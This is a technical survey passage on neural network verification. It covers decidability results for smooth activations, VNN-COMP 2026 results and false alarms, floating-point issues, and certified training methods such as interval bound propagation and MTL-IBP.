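Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which networks can already compute, and inverting a logarithm gives an exponential. A complete verifier for these networks could therefore decide enough statements to solve Tarski's problem.

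The second direction needs NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would give a complete verifier, but a negative answer wouldn't rule one out. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) note in *Verisig* that a positive answer would follow from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory. They also prove that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under conditions they call mild. One condition is that e raised to each first-layer bias is rational. But e raised to a non-zero rational power is never rational, so a network with rational biases meets this condition only if its first-layer biases are all 0.

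The known hardness results also don't prove that verification is undecidable. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), Wurm proved in 2023 that verification is ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activations, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is probably harder than any in NP, but algorithms for it exist. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024), Wurm shows that the usual robustness problems stay in coNP if the activations are piecewise linear and the input region has flat sides. With activations similar to the exponential, he warns, these problems might become as hard as Tarski's problem. Even finding the largest output for a single input might then be impossible, because a computer can only approximate the outputs and two of them might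 be exactly equal.

Some related problems are undecidable. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for the earlier case of a ReLU controller that runs with no time limit, even if the controller has a single hidden layer and the system starts from one known state. Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, prove that training is undecidable for networks with sinusoidal activations. Neither result covers a single pass through a trained sigmoid network.

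For a single pass over a bounded region, splitting the region finely enough proves the property if the smallest margin is positive. If the smallest margin is negative, testing more and more inputs eventually finds a counterexample, and computing that input's output precisely enough confirms it. Running both searches together therefore gives a correct answer unless the smallest margin is exactly 0, in which case neither search ends.

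Allowing a small tolerance removes this case. In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues considered a version with a tolerance δ. The algorithm must report a possible violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, it may give either answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid, GELU, Swish and other common activations, even with six neurons per hidden layer.

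The problem is in NP because approximate arithmetic is enough to check a proposed input. One can compute the network's output to within δ/4 and accept the input if the computed distance from the forbidden region is at most 1.5δ. An input whose output is within δ of the region has a computed distance of at most 1.25δ, while in a network that stays more than 2δ away, every input has a computed distance above 1.75δ. The hardness proof uses smooth activations to imitate a ReLU network of width four. Four neurons carry its values forward and two more approximate each ReLU, which keeps the total error below δ/4.

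A verifier that solves this version always stops, but it can still raise false alarms. Even when the property holds, it must report a possible violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and it may report one if the closest output is up to 2δ away.

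## How often do these verifiers fail in practice?

At the 2026 competition for neural network verifiers, a simple tool that used bound propagation without splitting proved 544 properties. The winner, which also splits, proved 1,982. Loose bounds explain much of this gap, but the simple tool also ran on a machine without a graphics processor, and the designers of some benchmarks had removed the properties that plain bound propagation could prove.

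### The competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run every year since 2020. Thirteen tools competed in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track is made up of the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants vote for, and in 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and each team chooses between machines with a GPU and one with more CPU cores.

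A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so if one tool reports that a property holds and another reports a violation, the second tool has to supply an input that violates the property. If no tool can supply one, every "holds" answer counts as correct.

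Nobody checks the proofs themselves. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, uses optimisation to find the most extreme outputs it can, and reports that a property holds if those outputs rule out a violation. Its team calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still received credit in the results for 204 verified properties, including 115 of the 139 true ones on the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu.

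### Bound propagation without splitting

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal verifier called SuperSimple. It first attacks the network to look for a counterexample. If the attack fails, it runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and it returns "unknown" if their bounds aren't tight enough. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds with the same software library but adds branch and bound, constraints that relate several neurons, and an exact solver for small networks.

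The table shows how many properties each of them proved on eight of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Non-linear functions | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | ReLU | 120 | 121 |
| Distribution shift (distorted digits) | ReLU, sigmoid | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | ReLU | 161 | 418 |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | ReLU, sigmoid, squares, sine and cosine | 17 | 62 |
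| NN4Sys (computer systems) | ReLU, sigmoid | 26 | 194 |
| Yolo (object detection) | ReLU, sigmoid | 8 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | ReLU | 0 | 127 |

SuperSimple was much better at disproving properties than at proving them. Across the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs.

α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, showing that 139 of the properties are true. SuperSimple failed to prove 85 of those 139, or 61%. These failures are almost certainly false alarms rather than timeouts, because the networks have only 300 neurons and the time limit was almost two minutes. The malware networks are up to about a hundred times larger, yet SuperSimple failed to prove only one true property there. Network size is therefore a poor guide to whether bound propagation will work. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of inputs, which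 leaves many neurons unstable.

The safeNLP result is easier to explain because its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Each input region is a 30-dimensional box around the numerical representations of several rewordings of a sentence. The pre-activation bounds are exact, as they were for the one-layer MNIST network that Salman and colleagues tested. SuperSimple's failures on 257 of the 418 true properties must therefore come from enclosing each ReLU separately, apart from any cases where α-CROWN stopped before finding the best slopes.

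In ml4acopf, a ReLU network predicts how to run a power grid, and a second part of the network computes how far the prediction violates physical constraints. The second part contains the squares, sigmoids, sines and cosines, which the designers built into the network because the competition's language for properties had no trigonometric functions. PyRAT, a zonotope verifier that also splits, proved 34 properties on this benchmark, twice as many as SuperSimple but little more than half as many as the winner.

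For Yolo, the form of the property may matter as much as the activations. A Yolo network predicts several boxes around objects in a picture, and the property is that at least one box still identifies the right object after any permitted change to the picture. This can be true even if each box is wrong for some permitted change. In that case, a verifier that bounds each box separately over all permitted changes can't prove the property, however tight its bounds are.

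### Filtered benchmarks and missing results

The α,β-CROWN team, who proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark, removed every image that plain CROWN could verify before choosing 100 images for each of two networks. They filtered the TinyImageNet benchmark in a similar way, and there SuperSimple proved no properties while the winner proved 139. SuperSimple could therefore succeed on these two benchmarks only where α-CROWN improves on CROWN, so the zero for CIFAR-100 doesn't mean that bound propagation is useless on those networks.

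It may also have run out of time, since it had only 100 seconds per image and no graphics processor. With a graphics processor, α,β-CROWN proved some of the TinyImageNet properties in about a second, which suggests that those properties needed little or no splitting.

SuperSimple is missing from the results of eight benchmarks, on which the winner proved 375 properties. The results leave out any tool that timed out on every instance, and SuperSimple may also lack support for some of the operations in these networks. Excluding these eight benchmarks as well as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and the winner proved 1,341, which raises SuperSimple's share of the winner's total from 27% to 41%.

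Neither percentage is the failure rate on an ordinary set of images, because benchmark designers also choose the remaining instances for their difficulty. Instances that are trivial to prove or disprove are of little use in a competition. The designers of ml4acopf adjusted the size of the perturbations until a simple attack no longer succeeded, and those of another benchmark selected images for specially trained networks by how long α,β-CROWN took to verify them.

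### The vision transformers

The regular track also included two small vision transformers with two or three layers, three attention heads and roughly 70,000 weights. The α,β-CROWN team simplified them by replacing the usual normalisation with a version that doesn't divide by a quantity computed from the input. The benchmark has 100 CIFAR-10 images for each network, with ε = 1/255 and a limit of 100 seconds per image. Its designers removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images on which a strong attack succeeded.

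α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. PyRAT, which has zonotope rules for softmax and several other non-linear functions, proved 70, and NeuralSAT, a verifier that combines bound propagation with techniques from logic solvers, proved 63. It's tempting to conclude that attention is especially hard for zonotopes, since PyRAT proved 57% as many properties as the winner here and 80% as many across the regular track. But PyRAT was just as far behind on TinyImageNet, with 75 proofs against 139, and those networks contain no attention.

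ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties hold, typically taking about a second for each. This could be correct, because the attack had failed on every image in the benchmark. But no other tool proved more than 123, and on CIFAR-100 ACT proved only 35 properties while the winner proved 127. No tool found a counterexample on the transformers, so a program that always printed "holds" would have earned the same 2,000 points as ACT. The α,β-CROWN team warn that excluding images on which the attack succeeded may prevent the benchmark from revealing unsound verifiers.

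ACT did worse on the distribution-shift benchmark, where eight of the 72 properties have known counterexamples. It gave a valid counterexample for one of the eight and lost points on the other seven. The results don't show whether it reported those seven as true or supplied invalid counterexamples.

ACT's answers also affected the other tools' scores. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the rest get proportionally lower scores, so α,β-CROWN received 61.5 for the transformers instead of 100.

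The number of false alarms on this benchmark is therefore uncertain. If all 200 images are robust, α,β-CROWN failed on 77 true properties, or 38.5%, but the figure is lower if some of those 77 images have undiscovered adversarial examples. Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved. More than a third of these were transformer instances, which make up only 6% of the track.

The 2025 competition is little help in judging these results. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a ranking of seven tools, which included neither ACT nor SuperSimple. The points for right and wrong answers didn't change between 2025 and 2026, and α,β-CROWN and PyRAT finished first and third in both years. But the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, and PyRAT moved from a CPU to a GPU, so a higher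 total in 2026 wouldn't necessarily mean that its abstractions had improved. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions include benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026 by proving 1,947 properties. Two researchers built it in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. It uses zonotopes, slope optimisation and splitting, as the established tools do.

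### Properties whose answer is known

*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses the lack of known answers by building counterexamples into networks to detect false proofs. Standard attacks have difficulty finding these counterexamples. The 2026 competition used a version with 60 instances. Five tools each proved 14 properties, and SuperSimple proved 11 without losing any points. NeuralSAT lost points on eight instances and α,β-CROWN on one.

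Testing for false alarms, by contrast, requires properties that are certain to be true. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built 225 instances with such properties in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, and gave five leading verifiers ten minutes per instance, without a graphics processor.

| Verifier | Proved, out of 225 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 |
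| PyRAT | 160 |
| Marabou | 122 |
| nnenum | 105 |

Every missing proof here is a real failure, but some are not caused by loose bounds. PyRAT, for example, couldn't process 18 networks with an unusual form of attention.

Some of the constructions exploit the weakness of single-neuron relaxations directly. One subtracts two ReLUs that share the same input s:

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c.

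ReLU never decreases, so the difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative when b ≥ c. Suppose s is in [−1, 1], b = 0.5 and c = −0.5. At s = −0.5, both ReLUs output 0, but the triangle relaxation allows the second to output 0.125, so the verifier's lower bound for the difference is −0.125. If the network adds 0.1 to the difference, the result is always positive, but the verifier can't prove it with the triangle relaxation.

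Troxell and colleagues put many such pairs into convolutional networks. All five verifiers can split a problem into cases, but none proved more than 36 of these 46 instances. All five proved all 50 instances of another construction, in which each layer shrinks any perturbation.

They also looked for features of an instance that correlated with timeouts. A larger share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin between the labels was sensitive to only a few input coordinates. But on one benchmark of convolutional networks, at most two verifiers could prove each of seven hard instances, and in all seven the margin was sensitive to more than 1,000 coordinates. The share of unstable neurons is therefore not enough on its own to predict whether a verifier will fail.

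### Adding unstable neurons without changing the function

The competition can't isolate the effect of the activations, because its benchmarks also differ in depth, size, training, input region and property. A tool called Relusplitter makes a more controlled comparison possible. It rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable while its output stays the same for every input. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, illustrate it with the neuron

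ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1), with x₁ in [1, 4] and x₂ in [1, 2].

The input to this ReLU lies in [3, 7], so the neuron is stable. Relusplitter picks a number inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

- a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5),
- b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 3.5),
- the output, ReLU(a − b + 4.5).

The difference a − b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, so the output is the same as before. But a and b are both unstable, and a verifier that encloses them separately loses precision, as it does when a network computes x as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The exact range of a − b + 4.5 is still [3, 7], but the DeepZ rule gives [2.06, 7.94] and DeepPoly gives [1.5, 7]. A verifier that splits neurons also has two more neurons to split.

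The rewritten network is larger and one layer deeper, which alone could slow down a verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore made a control version with the same number of extra neurons and layers, but chose its weights so that the stable neurons they replaced stayed stable. They started from instances that the verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, tripled the time limit for the new versions and took the median of five runs. The table gives each running time as a multiple of the original network's.

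| Networks | Verifier | Control, mean | Destabilised, mean | Destabilised, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| MNIST, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| MNIST, fully connected | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| MNIST, fully connected | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
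| CIFAR-10, convolutional | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

On the MNIST networks, the extra neurons had little effect while they were stable, but making them unstable multiplied the average running time by 6 to 13. A few very slow instances account for most of this increase. For α,β-CROWN, the median instance took only 10% longer, while the worst took about 150 times as long. Li and Nguyen attribute the low medians to the many trivial instances, where starting the program and loading the network take up most of the running time.

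The averages probably understate the effect, because a verifier that reached the time limit would have needed longer. All four verifiers had solved all 41 original MNIST instances. After the rewriting, Marabou timed out on 13, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. On the CIFAR-10 networks, 55 rewritten instances timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. Only seven of these could be solved with a 20-minute limit, although the original versions had all taken less than two minutes.

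The control is less convincing for the residual networks, where α,β-CROWN took four times as long on average even on the control version. One possible reason is that Relusplitter replaces whole filters in convolutional networks, including outputs that are already unstable, so the control version contains two unstable copies of each of those outputs.

These experiments show that unstable ReLUs can make verification much slower even when the function, the property and the size of the network stay the same. They measure the running time of verifiers that split, not how many more false alarms a single run of DeepPoly or CROWN would raise. The 2026 competition included a Relusplitter benchmark, on which SuperSimple proved 28 of 96 true properties, but the results combine the original and rewritten networks.

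No similar experiment exists for smooth activations, because replacing a ReLU with a sigmoid changes the function the network computes. The competition results are also inconclusive. SuperSimple proved 83% of the true distribution-shift properties, whose networks contain sigmoids, but only 39% on each of ACAS Xu and safeNLP, whose networks use only ReLUs. Its low score on ml4acopf may be because sines and sigmoids are hard to enclose, but those networks also contain many ReLUs, and nobody has measured how much each contributes to the low score.

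### Floating-point errors

If a property only just holds, rounding can make the right answer unclear. Two programs can run the same network on the same input and get slightly different outputs, so one may find a violation where the other doesn't.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated constraints. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property can be true for the stated input region but false for a slightly larger one. Troxell and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers used a majority vote to settle disagreements caused by such tolerances.

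Since 2026, the input a tool submits as a counterexample has to lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its counterexample to penalise another tool for claiming a proof. For example, if the margin between two labels must stay positive and the organisers' program computes a margin of 0.00005 for the submitted input, a tool that reports a violation and a tool that reports a proof both receive 10 points. Nobody can say whether an "unknown" on such an instance would be a false alarm.

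The number of incorrect results is also hard to interpret, because it includes missing and invalid counterexamples. The tool Agate has 955 incorrect results, which its author blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT lost points on 86 instances and nnenum on 54. Their counterexamples may have narrowly failed the stricter check, but false proofs would look the same in the published totals.

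Troxell and colleagues produced errors of this kind deliberately. For some small ReLU networks, they used an exact solver to compute the smallest perturbation that changes the label, then set ε to 99.9% of it. Several verifiers reported counterexamples, although none should exist. The solver also uses floating-point arithmetic, so even the conclusion that none should exist depends on its numerical accuracy.

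When they set ε slightly above the computed limit instead, a widely used verifier reported false properties as proven. The cause was a bug in how it handled properties with several alternative conditions, and its developers have since fixed the bug.

Floating-point rounding errors can also invalidate a proof. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for these errors when it runs on a CPU, but they don't claim this for GPUs. PyRAT ran on a CPU in the 2025 competition and on a machine with a GPU in 2026, so the guarantee may not cover all of its 1,586 proofs from 2026.

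## Can networks be trained so that the verifier succeeds?

Training can produce networks on which even a box verifier succeeds, but these networks misclassify more images than conventionally trained ones. Mao and colleagues' convex barrier only shows that each relaxation fails on some networks, so a designer can look for others that do the same job. Designers usually find them through certified training, which computes the loss from a verifier's bounds instead of the network's actual outputs. Reducing that loss tightens the bounds by changing the weights.

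### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss that is small when the correct label's score is well above the others. Robustness depends on the largest loss over the input region, but computing it exactly is as hard as complete verification. Adversarial training runs an attack to find an input in the region and reduces the loss there, which is never larger than the true maximum. The resulting networks often resist attacks but remain hard to verify. Certified training uses a verifier to compute an upper bound on the largest loss and reduces that bound.

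With boxes, the method is called interval bound propagation. One training step for an image with correct label t works as follows:

1. Start with a centre c, the image's pixel values, and a radius r, which is ε for every pixel.
2. At an affine layer with weights W and constants b, replace the centre with Wc + b and the radius with |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. At a ReLU layer, apply ReLU to the lower limit c − r and the upper limit c + r, and compute the new centre and radius from the results.
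4. For every wrong label i, compute an upper limit dᵢ on the score of i minus the score of t.
5. Compute the loss ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)).
6. Compute the gradient of this loss and change the weights slightly to reduce it.

If every dᵢ is negative, the box verifier has proved that the network is robust around this image. Training usually begins with a small ε and raises it gradually.

Suppose two neurons both carry the input x, and the next layer computes w₁x + w₂x. The result is x with either w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 or w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0, but the first choice makes the box three times as wide, as in the earlier example of 2x − x. The ordinary training loss is the same for both choices. The box loss is smaller for the second, so certified training that starts from the first lowers w₁ and raises w₂. Certified training also discourages cancellation that the network needs, which limits what the network can learn.

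Both effects appear in an experiment by Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR10 with boxes at ε = 2/255, then ran a complete verifier and an attack. The verifier proved 45.36% of the test images robust, and the attack failed on the same share, so no images were left undecided. But the network classified only 54.92% of the unperturbed images correctly.

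MTL-IBP, a newer method, combines the box loss with the loss from an attack. The combined loss is no longer an upper bound on the true loss, but a sound verifier still checks the trained network. On the same architecture, MTL-IBP raised standard accuracy (the share of unperturbed images classified correctly) to 67.03% and certified accuracy to 53.81%. The attack failed on 55.18% of the images, which leaves 1.37% undecided.

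### Does a suitable network always exist?

In principle, boxes are precise enough for any continuous function, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive error. There is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

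Here [l, u] is the exact range of f on B, and n#(B) is the range that a box verifier computes for n. The same network works for every box. Since a single point is a box, n approximates f to within δ everywhere.

Their construction controls the surplus in three stages.

1. It cuts f horizontally into slices of height at most δ/2, which add up to f apart from a constant.
2. For each slice, it lays a grid over the inputs and adds up "bumps". A bump is a small network that outputs 1 on one box of the grid and falls to 0 before the neighbouring grid points.
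3. It clips each sum at 1, so a box verifier can misjudge a slice by at most the slice's height.

For a given input box, slices well below the range of f evaluate to exactly 1, and slices well above it evaluate to exactly 0. Only two slices at each end of the range can be imprecise, so the error at each end is at most δ.

The networks can be enormous, mainly because they may need so many bumps. The number of ReLUs in one bump grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the bump's depth grows with the logarithm of that number. For a 784-pixel image, a bump takes several thousand ReLUs in 13 layers. Even if the grid only cuts each pixel's range in half, there are three intervals per pixel and 3⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10³⁷⁴, and a slice may need a bump for every box on which f is large. Baader and colleagues leave the question of the required network size to future work.

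*Abstract Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and Jha, 2020) extended the theorem to many other activation functions. The extended theorem covers any function that approaches different limits on the left and right and stays between them, as sigmoid and tanh do. It also covers a function t if copies of t can be combined into such a function. For ReLU, ELU and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), the difference t(x) − t(x − 1) works. This difference doesn't work for GELU or Swish, because both dip below 0, so the difference is negative for some inputs although its left limit is 0.

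The proof again uses slices and a grid, but builds the bumps from steep steps. Multiplying a sigmoid's input by a large number makes its output almost jump from 0 to 1, and subtracting one such step from another gives a bump. Suppose a robust classifier exists for a set of images and its output is never exactly on the decision boundary near them. Wang and colleagues conclude that some network then agrees with the classifier on those images, and that a box verifier can prove this network robust.

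Interval bound propagation needs little change for sigmoid and tanh. Both functions always increase, so the best box for their output runs from the value at the lower limit to the value at the upper limit. The method has also been used in training a transformer. For one of the two vision transformers in the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list a box loss with a weight of 0.01 alongside adversarial training. That model has a standard accuracy of 62.21%, compared with 59.78% for the other, which was trained without the box loss. The two also differ in depth, patch size and training ε, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the box loss.

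### Three points that defeat every box-provable network

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no ReLU network can classify a certain set of three points in a way that can be fully verified with boxes. This appears to contradict the earlier ReLU theorem, which the same three researchers proved.

In one example, a network's output should be positive at every distance less than 1 from the point 0, and negative at every distance less than 1 from the points −2 and 2. The verifier has to prove this for every closed interval inside (−3, −1), (−1, 1) or (1, 3). The function 1 − |x| has the required signs, and a network with one hidden layer can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). But on [−0.9, 0.9], the box verifier computes a lower bound of 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, so it can't prove that the output is positive there.

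Rewriting the network can't solve the problem, for the following reason.

1. The output changes sign at −1 and 1, so it equals 0 at both points.
2. The verifier has to prove a positive output on intervals that come as close to −1 and 1 as we like. Box limits change continuously, so the lower limit over [−1, 1] must be exactly 0.
3. A box verifier adds the lower limits of a sum's terms separately. The total can match the true output at both ends only if every term reaches its own lower limit at −1 and again at 1.
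4. At least one term's lower limit must rise when the interval shrinks. The same argument applies to the neuron that produces this term, and so on back to the input. But x reaches its lower limit only at −1, and −x reaches its lower limit only at 1.

The three-point theorem is compatible with the existence theorem of Baader and colleagues because the three regions in this example touch. If the verifier only has to cover distances up to 0.99, there are gaps between the regions, so a continuous function can equal 1 on the middle region and −1 on the other two, and change sign in the gaps. With δ = 0.5, the existence theorem then gives a network that can be verified with boxes. The same argument gives another network for 0.999, or for any other fixed distance below 1. The three-point theorem only rules out a single network that works for all distances below 1.

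Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that applies even when there are gaps, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose points with alternating labels are 2 apart, and the verifier must prove robustness around each point up to distance α. It cannot do so for any such network if there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which means nine or more for α = 0.5 and 25 or more for α = 0.1. The networks constructed for the existence theorem have more layers.

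Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation of why certified accuracy remains far below standard accuracy. This claim goes further than their theorems support. For any finite set of images, if there are gaps between the regions around images with different labels, some deep network has a box proof for every image. Baader and colleagues point out that if training doesn't find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimisation failed. Finding a suitable network may still be hard. Mirman and colleagues cite a result that translating an arbitrary network into a form that boxes can analyse is NP-hard.

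### Why tighter bounds can make training worse

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports that, in practice, training with a tighter relaxation can give lower certified accuracy. This is unexpected because a tighter relaxation exaggerates the worst case less. With a perfect optimiser, a relaxation that is always at least as tight as another could never lead to lower certified accuracy. The table shows results for one convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.3, with the same relaxation used for training and verification. Tightness is the area under a curve of certified accuracy against ε, measured on an ordinarily trained network.

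| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| DeepPoly/CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

hBox keeps exact linear expressions except at unstable ReLUs, where it uses a fresh interval. CROWN-IBP computes pre-activation bounds with boxes and makes only the final backward pass with CROWN. Boxes had the best result on five of the six combinations of data and network in the study, and CROWN-IBP was slightly better on the sixth.

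The paper attributes the paradox to two properties of the loss, one of which is discontinuity. Suppose training should raise the lower bound on the output of the network ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is in [−1, 1] and w is the only adjustable weight. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is always 1, and a box verifier finds it. DeepPoly also gets 1 when w is 0 or negative. When w becomes positive, its area rule switches to the sloping lower line, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1, and following the gradient increases w. Reducing w by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient contains no information about this jump.

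The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move along a straight line, box bounds change piecewise linearly. In DeepZ and DeepPoly, the slope u/(u − l) is a fraction whose numerator and denominator both depend on those weights, and such fractions are multiplied together across layers. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the worst case. A function that complicated can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

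Five relaxations are too few to separate these causes, so the researchers also tested discontinuity directly with deliberately loosened boxes. One version widened every pre-activation interval by 1 at each end and reached an average certified accuracy of 80.0%. Other versions widened each interval by a varying amount below 1, which jumped as its endpoints changed. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, but the one with the most jumps reached only 57.0%. Looseness can't explain this drop, because that version's bounds were tighter than the first version's. When the widening was only 0.01, the jumps did not visibly reduce accuracy.

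Repairing the tighter relaxations was difficult. Removing the jumps from DeepPoly, for example, made its bounds much looser, and none of the modified relaxations did better than boxes.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues kept the relaxations and smoothed the loss instead. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This average has no jumps, and its local optima are less sharp. In the example with one weight, the original bound has slope 1 at w = 0.05, but the smoothed bound with σ = 0.1 has a slope of about −2.8, so training lowers w and reaches the region where the bound is 1. Too small a σ leaves bad local optima in place, and too large a σ flattens the good ones as well.

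The average cannot be computed exactly, so two approximations were tried. The first, PGPE, evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite random changes and estimates the slope from the differences in loss. This table compares the certified accuracy of PGPE and ordinary gradient training on a small convolutional network, measured with the same complete verifier.

| Data and ε | Boxes, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | DeepPoly, PGPE |
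|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly training overtook ordinary box training at the smaller ε on each data set but not at the larger one. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large regions need the stronger restriction that boxes impose on the weights.

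The second approximation, RGS, averages the gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights and runs up to 40 times faster. On the CIFAR10 network from the first experiment, with 281,000 weights, it raised DeepPoly's certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. Ordinary DeepPoly training had beaten box training by almost 8 percentage points on this network, so the paradox doesn't hold for every network and every ε. On a network with 1.25 million weights, RGS with DeepPoly reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

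It is less clear why RGS works. In the example with one weight, every sampled gradient is 0 or 1, so their average can never point across the jump. The improvement therefore can't come from removing discontinuities in the way the theory describes. DeepPoly training also required too much computation for the largest network, which has 17.2 million weights. On that network, MTL-IBP reached 63.24% certified accuracy, the highest in the CIFAR10 experiments.

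### The price in 2026

The 2026 competition included a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, which Konstantin Kaulen built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each image.

| Data and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
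| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Networks trained without regard to robustness classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training therefore lowers standard accuracy by more than 9 percentage points even at 2/255, and by more than 37 at 8/255. Progress at the larger ε has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues reported that the best certified accuracy at 8/255 was 32.04%, for a network with 49.49% standard accuracy.

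Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, which makes it hard to compare the first two networks. If every image that timed out were robust, the true share of robust images would be 72.62% for the ordinary CNN-7 and 74.61% for the wide one, even though the wide one has the lower certified accuracy. Kaulen considers verification time a growing obstacle to progress in certified training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its robustness.

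For the competition, he chose ten images per network based on how long α,β-CROWN had taken to process them: two that took at most 10 seconds, two that took between 10 and 100 seconds, three that took longer, and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN proved 27 of these 60 properties and found 11 counterexamples. Vibecheck proved 22, NeuralSAT 16 and PyRAT 6. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

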